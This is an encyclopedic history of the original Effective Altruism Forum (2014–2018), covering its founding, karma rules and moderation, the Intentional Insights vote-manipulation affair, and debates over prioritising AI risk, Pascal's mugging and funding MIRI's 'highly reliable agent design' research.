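# The original Effective Altruism Forum (2014–2018) and its early debates on AI risk

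## Who founded the forum and how it worked

The original Effective Altruism Forum was a volunteer-run website where people interested in effective altruism published essays, commented on them and voted on both. It opened on 10 September 2014 at effective-altruism.com. The volunteers handed it to a charity in 2017, and in late October 2018 the old address began redirecting to the site that replaced it.

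Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Much of the debate within it is about cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problem areas, such as global poverty, animal welfare and AI risk, to decide where money and work do the most good. AI risk here is the risk that very capable AI systems cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe.

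Many of the forum's first users came from LessWrong, a community site for people who want to improve their reasoning and decision-making. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that took over the forum in 2017, began in 2011 as an umbrella body for two smaller groups, one promoting pledges to give and the other advising on careers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on the mathematics of safe AI in these years, started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Timeline of effective altruism*. Open Philanthropy, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, was a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2016 it asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess MIRI papers before deciding on a grant, and Nate Soares of MIRI answered them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy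 Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

### The volunteers

Ryan Carey, a doctor from Melbourne who was studying bioinformatics at Imperial College London, founded and ran the forum. *Timeline of Felicifia* lists him among the people behind the 2008 relaunch of Felicifia, an earlier discussion site about utilitarian ethics, and credits him with its wiki. Felicifia stopped accepting new users in October 2014, a few weeks after the EA forum opened.

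Carey wanted LessWrong's features for a different audience. In *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum* (2014), posted on LessWrong, he planned a site with a searchable archive, meetup notices, nested comments, a karma system, introductory reading and a running list of posts from other EA blogs. Mihai Badic designed the site, and the software firm Trike Apps built it in about a month from LessWrong's code, which was based on Reddit's. Carey told users that October that Badic had donated some of his time and that Trike had charged nothing. The forum initially had no institutional affiliation.

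Trike put the code on GitHub so that outside programmers could improve it, and .impact, a network of EA volunteers later renamed Rethink Charity, did most of the later maintenance. The handover notice, *Changes to the EA Forum* (2017), thanked Tom Ash, Peter Hurford and Patrick Brinich-Langlois. Trike was still hosting the site for free at the time. In the first weeks, users asked for tagging, email notifications and separate sections, but Carey mostly postponed these requests because he was reluctant to ask more of people who were working unpaid.

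Carey stocked the new forum with the contents of an invite-only group blog that had occupied the same address, along with other essays he had picked. The blog's dates are a little uncertain. EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* page gives 2012 to 2014, while the timeline has it appearing at effective-altruism.com around June 2013. Carey put the back catalogue at roughly 100 posts. He also said the old blog had averaged 0.1 posts a week. At that rate 100 posts would have taken nearly twenty years, so much of the back catalogue must have come from elsewhere. One piece he advertised as part of it, Scott Alexander's "Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others", had first appeared on LessWrong in December 2010.

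People posted much more often on the forum than they had on the blog. Carey counted 36 new posts in the first three weeks and 43 after a month. Readership then grew slowly. Google Analytics recorded 314,789 pageviews in the forum's first year and 345,832 in its second, an increase of just under 10 percent. Traffic peaked in December and January, when many people in the movement decide where to donate. The forum was fairly small even by the movement's standards. About 77,000 people visited it in 2016, compared with more than 834,000 for the careers site 80,000 Hours.

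### Posts, comments and karma

Users replied directly beneath individual comments, so several arguments could run side by side under one post. Carey's *10 reasons to explore the new Effective Altruism Forum* contrasted this with Facebook, where comments ran in one long line and a joke could derail the conversation. From October 2014, a blue outline marked comments posted since a user's last login, so users could still notice a late reply deep in a thread.

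Any registered user could vote a post or comment up or down, and a user's karma was the number of upvotes received minus the number of downvotes. Higher-rated posts were more visible by default, and enough downvotes hid a comment. A sidebar listed the month's top users. The all-time leaderboard counted karma from articles ten times as much as karma from comments, according to the EA Forum FAQ as it stood in May 2018.

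Publishing also depended on karma. Newcomers could comment and vote at once, but at launch they needed 30 karma to publish a post. They had to earn it through comments, where 35 upvotes and 5 downvotes were just enough, or they could email Carey a draft instead. Vipul Naik, Evan Gaensbauer and Jacy Anthis were the first to reach 30, and Naik did so in three days with six contributions. On 10 October 2014 Carey cut the requirement to 10. Volunteers later lowered it to 5 in a round of improvements announced in *11 changes to the effective altruism forum*.

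When posting required five karma, the threshold was close to a formality. In one *September open thread*, newcomers asked for enough upvotes to be allowed to post, and an established member vouched for one of them as a familiar and thoughtful presence on Facebook. By then, permission to post depended at least as much on being known to other members as on having written anything useful.

The high initial threshold was part of a plan for the opening month, when Carey wanted carefully chosen posts of general interest. His rule of thumb, given in the first *Open thread*, had four criteria: fun to read, substantial, relevant and reasoned. A piece that met three belonged on the forum, one that met two suited an open thread or the EA Facebook group, and one that met only one was "no good". Several users asked for subforums, or at least a second tier for small questions, because a newcomer might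 be too shy to post a simple question beside a finished essay. Carey refused, arguing that a young site needed all its users in one place and that LessWrong's division into a main section and a discussion section had been among its least popular features.

The forum's vote buttons were worded differently from LessWrong's. Robby Bensinger, a user, had pointed out that people tend to press "like" when they agree and "dislike" when they disagree, however good the argument, and that a karma system built on such votes tends towards groupthink. Carey followed his suggestion and labelled the buttons "I found this helpful" and "I didn't find this helpful". The change was easy to make but modest, since a vote still added or subtracted one point whatever the voter's motive. Nobody seems to have measured whether the labels changed how people voted.

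### Moderation

Carey moderated the forum at first, and Rebecca Raible and Alison Woodman did much of the work in the last couple of years before the handover. In 2021, Carey recalled in *Has anyone else noticed that the EA Forum moderation is quite intense of late?* that in 2014 he had proposed stepping in for spam, abuse, guilt-trips, and advocacy of socially or ecologically destructive acts. Otherwise he had expected "to be able to stay out of users' way". By 2017 the rules no longer mentioned guilt-trips, and moderators deleted spam, abuse, and material advocating major harm or illegal activities. Advertisements were unwelcome, and moderators might speak to people who were needlessly rude.

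After a month, Carey reported that he had not had to delete any comments, and he credited the users. They may have deserved the credit, but his report is weaker evidence for light moderation than it looks, because the site had gained the ability to moderate users' contributions only in the week or so before he wrote, and the posting threshold had limited the front page to approved authors and people whose earlier comments had been well liked. Volunteers later added the power to delete whole posts and promised that moderators would use it only on posts that were "completely irrelevant or contrary to the community's standards of decency".

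The moderators' workload also stayed light, at less than an hour a week in mid-2017. They spent most of that time checking new posts, removing spam and deciding what to do about comments that users had reported. By then they had deleted some comments, and one user thanked them for removing ones that advocated suicide.

Even before the site opened, people disagreed about whether such light moderation was wise. One commenter on Carey's LessWrong announcement hoped the forum would take seriously "Well-Kept Gardens Die by Pacifism", an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, warned that online communities decay when their members are too squeamish to throw anyone out. The commenter also wanted moderators to shut down "unproductive and divisive conversations" about race, gender and social justice, which the commenter thought had already damaged neighbouring atheist and rationalist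 communities.

Commenters objected that Yudkowsky had cited no studies and few concrete cases, and that his advice seemed to come from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where the only choice was to censor a message or leave it up. On a site with voting, they argued, readers can find the good material without anyone removing the bad. They added that large group blogs such as Daily Kos let members post freely and promote the best posts, and that controversial posts can bring in new readers. One commenter blamed heavy-handed moderation for discouraging people from writing on LessWrong and suggested that the new forum disable downvotes for the first few months.

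This side conceded that what suits a popular group blog may fail on a site meant for serious discussion, and that some people had left LessWrong because a single poor comment could ruin their day. Another participant thought that reaction bizarre and saw no reason to cater to it. But the point matters more than the participants recognized, because voting deals well with clutter but doesn't bring back good contributors who have left, and their votes are lost too. Carey's forum ended up closer to the voting camp, although the threshold and the hand-picked opening month did some of the gatekeeping that would otherwise have required deletions.

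Sorting by votes works only if the people voting and praising have no hidden stake in the result. *Concerns with Intentional Insights* (Kaufman, 2016), which appeared on the forum on 24 October 2016, laid out evidence that some of them did. Gregory Lewis, Oliver Habryka, Carl Shulman and Claire Zabel contributed to the post, which concerned an EA-aligned outreach group led by Gleb Tsipursky. According to the five writers, contractors paid by Tsipursky had left admiring comments on his posts on the forum and LessWrong without disclosing the connection. Tsipursky denied asking supporters for upvotes and demanded that his accusers prove it or withdraw. Six hours later, somebody produced a screenshot of him asking for upvotes in a group for Intentional Insights insiders. He later conceded that his denial had been "less than fully forthcoming". The writers also listed accusations that had turned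 out to be wrong, including a suspicion about his Twitter following that probably arose from a quirk of the tracking tool.

Little of this clearly broke the forum's rules. A favorable comment from a contractor is neither abuse nor a call to harm anyone, and a moderator could not call it spam without knowing who was paying the commenter. Volunteer moderators with an hour a week had little time to find that out. Users worked it out by matching account names across several sites and saving screenshots, which took them a while. Kaufman had raised doubts about the group's Facebook likes in February, and a longer public discussion followed in August. By the end of the year, the October post had 182 comments, apparently more than any other post on the forum.

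In his 2021 post, Carey argued that moderators rarely need to step into an argument, because users can already judge a person's reputation, argue back, or vote. The Intentional Insights affair partly supports that view. Open argument brought out the facts, though it took a great deal of unpaid work by five people. But votes were among the things being manipulated, so voting alone could hardly have corrected the problem.

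### Expectations about AI

In the launch announcement, Carey predicted that few users would want to discuss the technical aspects of artificial intelligence, anthropics (reasoning about what one's own existence is evidence for) or decision theory, and that those who did would prefer LessWrong. The commenter who had asked for strict moderation hoped the forum would not end up giving 10 percent of its conversations to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) but only 1 percent to government policy. Someone replied, perhaps joking, that a balanced forum would surely give AI 99 percent.

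AI rarely appeared in post titles in the forum's early weeks. Users posted fifty entries between 21 September and 15 October 2014, ending with Caleiro's *Open Thread 3* (2014). Eighteen were meetup notices, including one for Utrecht that has the only title mentioning artificial intelligence. The rest covered careers, donations, veganism, the psychology of giving and how to run the forum. However, a user in the first open thread already counted AI and other extinction risks among the movement's popular causes, though the user remarked that they looked outlandish next to poverty reduction.

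Carey's prediction and the commenter's worry could both prove right, since people can discuss the mathematics on another site and still argue at length about how much money AI deserves. Owen Cotton-Barratt raised the rivalry between causes within two weeks of the forum's launch, in his post "Cooperation in a movement supporting diverse causes". Technical discussion took longer to appear, but by 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy was using the forum to explain his doubts about MIRI's mathematical research.

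## Whether AI risk should outrank other causes

The argument over how much priority AI risk deserved reached readers well outside the movement in August 2015. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, attended the EA Global conference on Google's campus in Mountain View and wrote about it in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He worried that a movement that began with global poverty was turning to computer science research meant to forestall an AI apocalypse. He considered the case for that research a philosophical trick with tiny probabilities. He also suspected that the research might hasten the apocalypse, and that it was too convenient for its promoters. Carey replied within days in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015).

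Critics disputed three beliefs that anyone who puts AI ahead of other causes has to hold: that one person's work has a real chance of changing the outcome, that the change will be for the better, and that the future is worth protecting.

### The chance that one person matters

In Pascal's mugging, a puzzle devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to use secret powers to save a vast number of lives. You are almost certain he is lying. But if you judge offers by expected value, the size of the payoff times its probability, he can always make the offer worth accepting by promising to save more lives. Carey stressed that Yudkowsky had presented the puzzle as an unsolved problem and that MIRI had long since disowned this way of arguing for its work.

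People at the conference nonetheless told Matthews that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk beats fighting poverty, because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future. In a passage that *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) later highlighted, Matthews objected that this logic could "defend just about anything". He wrote that giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 1 in 10¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or by something nearer 1 in 10⁶⁶, which would save practically nobody. He had no faith that anyone could tell which figure was closer to the truth.

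Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that nothing is as unlikely as Matthews's lower figure, 1 in 10⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. This happens on the day Trump and Sanders tie in an election, and the researcher is carrying his second winning lottery ticket in a row. Alexander multiplied the odds of these events and got 1 in 10⁶⁵, which is ten times as likely as Matthews's figure.

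Matthews had doubted whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, and whether AI might remain a mere tool. Carey replied that someone unsure about such claims should put their probability "somewhere closer to 50%". A commenter who had also attended the conference objected that not knowing a probability doesn't put it near 50 percent. Nobody thinks a $1,000 donation has a 25 percent chance of saving humanity, and below that it is hard to say where the reasonable range stops.

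The commenter was right about donations. Even odds may be fair for a claim like "human-level AI is possible", but a donation matters only if several such claims are all true and the money then changes the outcome. Four independent claims at even odds have about a 6 percent chance of all being true, before accounting for the donor's own share. But Carey had a good answer about the bottom of the range, which was that a spread of possible probabilities averages out to a single one. Someone who gives even a 1 percent chance to the view that the odds are one in a million must put the overall odds at one in 100 million or higher, which is small but far above Matthews's lower figure.

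Other commenters wanted evidence that anyone could affect the outcome. Carey admitted this was harder to show. He listed some theoretical results, millions in donations, a popular book and meetings with the British and German governments, but conceded that none of it yet showed the path to safe AI. One reader said they weren't ready to put AI first because of this gap.

Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, tried to put a number on it that December. In *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (2015) he described somebody who sees a 10 percent chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within 100 years. This person also sees a 30 percent chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier. Five suitable researchers, starting now and continuing for their whole careers, contribute 1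 percent of that 30 percent. The team's chance of making the difference is then

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0003

or 0.03 percent, and each member's share is 0.006 percent, about 1 in 17,000. As a check, Wiblin noted that five people would have increased the existing effort by 20 percent, so crediting them with 1 percent of the solution seemed modest.

He had made a similar case in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012). By his estimate, a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result, and nobody dismisses campaigning as a Pascal's mugging. The imaginary AI researcher's chance is about six times the top of that range. If the team's effect is 100 times smaller than Wiblin supposed, each member's chance drops to about 1 in 1.7 million, which is still within the range. The effect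 would have to be about 600 times smaller for the chance to fall below the range.

So the work can be speculative without being a Pascal's mugging. Whether it does more good than buying malaria nets is a separate question, and a rough comparison needs to count only people alive today. If failure would kill all 8 billion of them, a 0.006 percent chance of preventing it is worth 480,000 lives. A chance 100 times smaller is worth 4,800 lives, or some 190,000 years of life at 40 years each. Alexander repeats an estimate that a doctor who gives away $15,000 a year can buy about 300 years of healthy life annually, or 12,000 over a 40-year career. Even with the smaller chance, AI work comes out ahead by a factor of about 16. But the lead disappears if Wiblin's figures were 1,600 times too high, and an error that large would not be astonishing for guesses of this kind. Wiblin himself said it was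 "completely reasonable" to think the numbers far too optimistic, and only wanted critics to argue about them.

Carey cited surveys in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, wrote that many people in AI safety were taking seriously an imminent burst of progress in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips, though he did not expect one himself. Compared with these views, Wiblin's 10 percent in a century now looks low, and raising it could increase his result as much as tenfold. But other terms in his estimate are smaller for someone starting today, because there may not be time for a whole career's work before the event, and five more people are a far smaller addition to a field that has grown enormously.

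Thornley (2026) pointed out on the new forum in April 2026 that a high risk doesn't by itself answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, in a post titled *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. In Thornley's example, God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50 percent, but you should still keep your wallet, because the chance that your money changes anything is negligible. Thornley thought the chance of making a difference was high enough for AI, since almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or a laboratory's chief executive. That is weak support, because the same is true of millions of people with no influence over either. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post replied that a high risk does settle what a whole society should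 do, since a society can plainly act on it. Donors and people choosing careers, who made up much of the forum's readership, still had to ask whether their own contribution would make a difference.

### Whether the work helps or harms

Another reader pointed out to Thornley that work with a small chance of averting disaster also has a small chance of causing one, and he agreed that the expected-value calculation should include both. If Wiblin's researcher has a 0.006 percent chance of helping and a 0.005 percent chance of doing equal harm, the expected value of the work falls by five-sixths.

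Matthews had raised this in 2015. He found it hard to think of ways to tackle the problem other than more AI research, which might itself bring the danger closer. Carey replied that people were also lobbying politicians, forecasting the technology and rallying researchers, and that the technical work aimed to advance safety faster than raw capability. He thought it would be odd if every one of these efforts increased the risk. But Matthews's objection would still hold if the harm from some efforts outweighed the good from the rest, or if nobody could tell whether it did.

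Jeff Kaufman emphasised the second possibility in a talk the same year in favour of prioritising global poverty. He argued that charities that run trials can find out when they are wrong, while someone who proves theorems to make AI safe may win mathematicians' respect and never learn that they were the wrong theorems. A forum user answered that people can reach true beliefs by reasoning alone, and that a driver who sees a flat tyre and a man lying motionless on the road should go to the man, even without medical training. The analogy shows why high stakes can justify acting in ignorance, but it doesn't help much if an untrained rescuer is as likely to injure the man as to save him.

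Ngo argued in *What just happened?* that safety researchers sped up AI. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers concerned with alignment, the problem of making AI do what its designers intend, developed the method at OpenAI. It made language models far more useful. OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained this way to one over 100 times larger that had learned only from example answers. Ngo traces ChatGPT back to WebGPT, a web-browsing model that one of its developers defended as a way to make AI more honest. At DeepMind, a safety researcher who had just come from OpenAI started the company's first large language model and then led the training of a chatbot with human feedback. Ngo adds that Anthropic described building the predecessor of its Claude models as tackling alignment directly.

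Ngo also criticizes the reasons people gave, such as the common one that rapid progress now would use up the easy gains and slow later, more dangerous progress. Ngo replies that people applied this argument to each ingredient of AI in turn, always assuming that some other ingredient would limit progress. A commenter defends a narrower version, arguing that if a capability arrives earlier, less computing power is available at that point, so the next steps take longer and people have more time with models that are nearly dangerous.

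Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that many of the worst faults in AI products are alignment faults, so any real progress on alignment will also help sell the products. He wanted the benefits counted too. Today's models, he wrote, mostly don't cause the havoc they could, and they reason in readable text that people can monitor. He conceded that he would have made many of the same choices as the researchers Ngo criticized, and that he should change course if those choices did more harm than good. Another commenter, Lukas, also argued that listing only a gamble's harms can't show that it failed.

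Ngo accepts that he can't do that accounting. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He complains more firmly that researchers used claims nobody could check, about what would otherwise have happened, to excuse whatever they wanted to do. His history therefore doesn't settle whether the work did more good than harm, but it does make Carey's reassurance harder to accept. It counts mainly against work inside AI companies. Ngo still favours fundamental research of the kind MIRI did, whose quality was a separate dispute, and his account doesn't show that the political work Carey listed backfired.

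### Whether the future is worth saving

Matthews had said that the case for prioritizing AI risk assumes unborn people count as much as living ones. Carey thought a much weaker assumption was enough, since the next dozen generations would together outweigh ours even if each mattered only a tenth as much. A commenter on Carey's post pointed out that for a hedonic utilitarian, who wants as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, human survival is good only if humanity adds more pleasure than suffering. Others replied that extinction is irreversible, so it makes sense to keep the option of survival open.

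The fullest challenge along these lines was *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, published in February 2018 by Jacy Reese (now Jacy Reese Anthis), an early user of the forum. Anthis accepted that the far future matters enormously but called its goodness "a tragically unexamined assumption". Anthis argued that powerful beings have always used weaker ones, and that future powers might create vast numbers of digital minds for labour, experiments, entertainment or threats. Anthis guessed that there was a 5 to 30 percent chance that humanity would never extend moral concern to all beings that can feel, and put the expected value of the far future close to zero. On that view, preventing extinction achieves little, and it would be better to widen the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account.

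Anthis was not persuaded by the argument that survival keeps humanity's options open, because it keeps bad options open as well as good ones, and only someone already optimistic about humanity's choices would want both. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the argument to justify optimism. It is weaker against people who are unsure, because later generations should know more than we do, and extinction would leave nobody to use that knowledge.

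Anthis then compared the two causes directly. If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, moving from worst to best gains twice as much as moving from extinction to best, though Anthis gave this little weight. Anthis considered the best argument for AI to be that technical research was probably somewhat easier than changing society's values. The deciding factor was that widening the moral circle was more neglected. Only one organisation in the movement, the Sentience Institute, which Anthis had co-founded, worked explicitly on this for the sake of the far future, while many worked on alignment. That comparison depends heavily on which organisations are counted. Anthis also gave a 2016 budget of about $7.5 million for a leading animal charity evaluator and its recommended charities, against $6.6 million for all AI alignment work, and by that measure AI was slightly more neglected.

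Gregory Lewis, who had offered the Sentience Institute $1,000 if Anthis published the post, was unconvinced. He argued that designers who care nothing for animals might still build an AI that learns better values than theirs, while even designers with the broadest moral concern might fail through selfishness, a technical mistake or an arms race. Lewis wrote that ranking work on values beside safety research would require a doctrine of "AI immaculate conception", on which only people free from moral error can create an AI that is free from it. He added that if designers' attitudes are what matter, a petting zoo at DeepMind looks like a better investment than a campaign against factory farming. Anthis thought such targeted efforts would provoke a backlash, and defended farm animal work because, like the feared futures, it involves huge numbers of ignored beings. Someone else pointed out that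 wild animals are more numerous and more neglected. Anthis replied that wild animal suffering resembles those futures less because nature causes it.

Lewis's first objection depends on how an AI would learn its values. Anthis replied that a process that refines human preferences may still reach different values depending on the preferences it starts with. A later commenter made the worry more concrete by citing Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who proposed in 2019 that AI should satisfy human preferences, which means it would value animals only to the extent that humans do. With a design like that, the public's concern for animals would matter a great deal. Anthis and the philosopher Paez developed the case further in *Moral circle expansion* (2021). Even if their case succeeds, it supports moving money between long-term causes rather than to the global poor.

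### Bias and global poverty

Matthews also attributed the enthusiasm for AI risk to the fact that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research is the best way to save the world. Carey complained that critics would call people worried about AI amateurs if they weren't computer scientists and self-serving if they were. Wiblin disputed Matthews's account in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (2015). He wrote that the people who worried early on were more often mathematicians, philosophers or people who worked across fields, and that many felt despair because they saw nothing useful they could do. He had come to the subject from genetics and economics himself. He thought a more likely bias was the old habit of believing that one lives at the turning point of history.

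Anthis had good reason to take bias seriously here because the ranking of causes rests so heavily on intuition, although where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Anthis listed possible biases on both sides. Fans of science fiction and people who pride themselves on their intelligence might lean towards AI, while vegans and people with good social skills might lean towards moral advocacy. Nobody measured how strong any of these biases were.

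According to one commenter, Matthews was most bothered by the manner of people who dismissed every other cause. Several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error". CEA staff replied on the forum that dismissing the suffering of the poor was indefensible, that people focused on AI were a minority, and that effective altruism remained "a big tent". They added that relieving poverty has long-term benefits, because healthier people get more schooling and build stronger economies. Alexander also wanted effective altruism to have room for everyone, and said that he gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on extinction risks.

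Calling global poverty a "rounding error" makes sense only if the calculation includes something like Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives. In an estimate like Wiblin's, with the team's effect cut a hundredfold and only living people counted, AI work beats poverty work by a factor that changing a few guesses would reverse. People who defended AI work by rejecting Pascal's mugging therefore could not consistently call poverty a rounding error.

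A movement can include people who rank causes differently, but someone still has to decide where the next dollar goes. One reader of the CEA reply observed that many people who wouldn't give their own next donation to AI would still want some of the world's money to go there. That claim is more modest than putting AI first, and probably easier to defend. The complaint nevertheless returned in 2018, in a dispute over CEA's handbook for newcomers.

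## Whether MIRI's mathematical research deserved funding

Donors who already believed that AI risk deserved money still had to decide what to fund. MIRI was an obvious candidate, but few outsiders could judge its research. Carey had expected such technical discussion to stay on LessWrong, but Nate Soares took questions on the forum in June 2015, a week or so after becoming MIRI's executive director, and MIRI raised money there the following year. In July 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, posted *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* on the forum because he thought its readers were the right audience.

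### What the research was for

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) was MIRI's attempt to describe in full mathematical terms how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. Dewey listed four main topics:

- Induction, or how to learn from experience. The best-known ideal, Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and favours the shorter ones, but it treats the reasoner as standing outside the world. A real AI that forecasts a data centre's electricity use has to allow for the electricity its own forecasting consumes.
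- Decision theory, or how to choose when other parts of the world depend on the same reasoning. If two copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate, neither can sensibly treat the other's choice as fixed, since both will choose the same thing.
- Logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that follow from what one already knows but take too long to work out. A program might need odds on the trillionth digit of pi being a 7 without having time to compute it.
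- Reasoning about more capable agents, which MIRI called Vingean reflection. A chess program deciding whether to hand its game to a stronger successor can't predict the successor's moves, or it would already play as well. It still needs grounds for trusting that the successor will try to win.

Together, the answers would describe an AI that pursues a goal in the world, leaving aside how much computation it would need. Dewey compared this to an improved version of AIXI, an existing mathematical description of an ideal agent. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, wrote in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016) that MIRI mostly studied how to build a system to do something in principle, with unlimited computing power, and worried less about making it practical.

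### The 2016 review and MIRI's donors

In his 2015 session, Soares named five open problems that largely overlap with Dewey's four topics. He said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of the five within five years. But when asked which work on existential risk was most neglected, he chose policy and international coordination, because an arms race makes it harder to ensure that someone builds a safe AI.

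For Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, MIRI submitted five recent results, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a program can reason about programs like itself. Four technical advisers and eight academics shared the reviewing, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work it could support. It likened the output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

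Open Philanthropy gave that much partly because it doubted its own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy also wanted to credit MIRI for describing the problem early, support a variety of approaches, and compensate MIRI's staff for time spent on the review.

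MIRI sought $750,000 from the public that autumn, with this verdict already on the record. It had received $589,248 from 251 donors by the end of the drive, and later gifts made up the difference. Gregory Lewis told Soares on the forum that if MIRI could not persuade Dewey, who had worked with it before, its chances of persuading the rest of the field looked poor. Soares accepted some of the blame for explaining the research badly. He also argued that reviewers had judged how hard the proofs were, when the real achievement was noticing that two natural ways of handling logical uncertainty conflict.

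Reconciling them had led to logical induction, MIRI's main new result that year. The method treats the probability of a mathematical statement as its price in a market where simulated traders bet, and it sets prices so that no trader can exploit them indefinitely. It also allows a limited kind of self-trust, in which a reasoner that expects its future self to be confident of a statement can treat that statement as probably true. By contrast, a system that could prove "whatever my future self proves is true" would be inconsistent.

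In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, Soares counted this as serious progress on two or perhaps three of his five problems, little more than a year after naming them. He also said that logical induction was not a tool for aligning AI systems and was "not terribly useful in isolation". So MIRI could be making good progress on its chosen problems even if Open Philanthropy was right that solving them would do little for safety. Soares attributed much of the disagreement to "diverging inchoate mathematical intuitions", which are hard for a donor to check.

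Some donors still gave to MIRI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had written about rival causes in the forum's first weeks, donated at the end of 2016 although neither MIRI's research agenda nor any other had convinced him. He thought the rest of the field needed researchers more than money. He also considered the comparison with a graduate student unfair, because formulating a vague problem mathematically for the first time can be harder than solving it afterwards. Ben Hoskin, who published yearly comparisons of AI charities under the name Larks, also endorsed MIRI that winter. Even Dewey and his colleague Nick Beckstead listed it among ten reasonable options for individual donors.

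### Dewey's estimates

Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for HRAD, and found most of them neither persuasive nor true to MIRI's views. He settled on a simple version:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide, designers will probably make many mistakes.
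3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the AI pursue aims its designers did not intend, with catastrophic results.

It follows that designers should first understand what they are doing, starting with such a description. Dewey agreed that the stakes were high, that some mistakes would be catastrophic, and that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying. But he doubted that HRAD would give designers the understanding they needed.

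| What Dewey was estimating | His figure |
|---|---|
| HRAD will apply to early advanced AI | about 25% |
| Mature HRAD would help significantly if people did little other alignment research | about 20% |
| Learning to reason from humans is more promising than HRAD | about 75% |
| HRAD will be very helpful, given reasonable amounts of other research | about 10% |

Dewey gave no formula for the last figure, 10 percent, which is a judgement rather than a product of the others. If HRAD had a 20 percent chance of helping on its own, and mattered only in the 25 percent of cases where the alternative was no better, the figure would be 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 percent. One way to reach 10 percent is to suppose that HRAD is more likely to help in those cases, say with a 40 percent chance, which gives 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. Dewey put question marks after the 25 and the 75, and thought it would be wrong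 to give MIRI's view a very low probability, such as 1 percent, when its staff had thought so carefully about AI risk.

He doubted that HRAD would apply, mainly because he had found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a real AI system's faults. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. He also thought that a theory might correctly describe a neural network as an approximation of some ideal and still be useless for understanding how the network fails.

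Dewey also counted it against HRAD that few AI researchers strongly advocated it. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, but he was fairly sure it was a significant advance because a handful who had examined it seriously thought well of it. He knew of no comparable support for HRAD among AI researchers. The distinction is reasonable, but it meant that even one well-qualified researcher's enthusiasm could change his view of HRAD.

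Dewey used "learning to reason from humans" to mean training an AI to think in steps that people demonstrate or approve, an idea he took largely from Christiano. The AI could then reach a very harmful decision only through a chain of steps that people endorsed. It could also learn to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. Christiano argued that the AI would not need a perfect understanding of what people want, since even a vague one includes the fact that they don't want to be killed. An AI with a roughly correct understanding would ask what to do and accept correction.

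Dewey nevertheless wanted someone to fund HRAD. He thought that other funders were likely to neglect it, that MIRI could use more money immediately, and that a 10 percent chance of the work being very helpful had some value. He wanted enough work to continue for people to find out if he was wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and was ambivalent about funding its growth. He also expected most of the value of his grants to come from drawing more people into the field, and HRAD attracted few.

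### The replies on the forum

Soares replied beneath Dewey's post that the summary was decent but needed a better third premise. He wrote that many decisions that look small early in a design make the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the choice in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character. That choice still causes security holes, and storing the text's length at the start would have been safer.

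Soares didn't expect most serious flaws to end in catastrophe. He thought a careful team would more likely fail to build advanced AI at all, or see clearly that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in time. This brings his view closer to that of Dewey, who also hoped that early failures would warn researchers when they needed deeper theory. They disagreed about whether researchers could still produce that theory by then.

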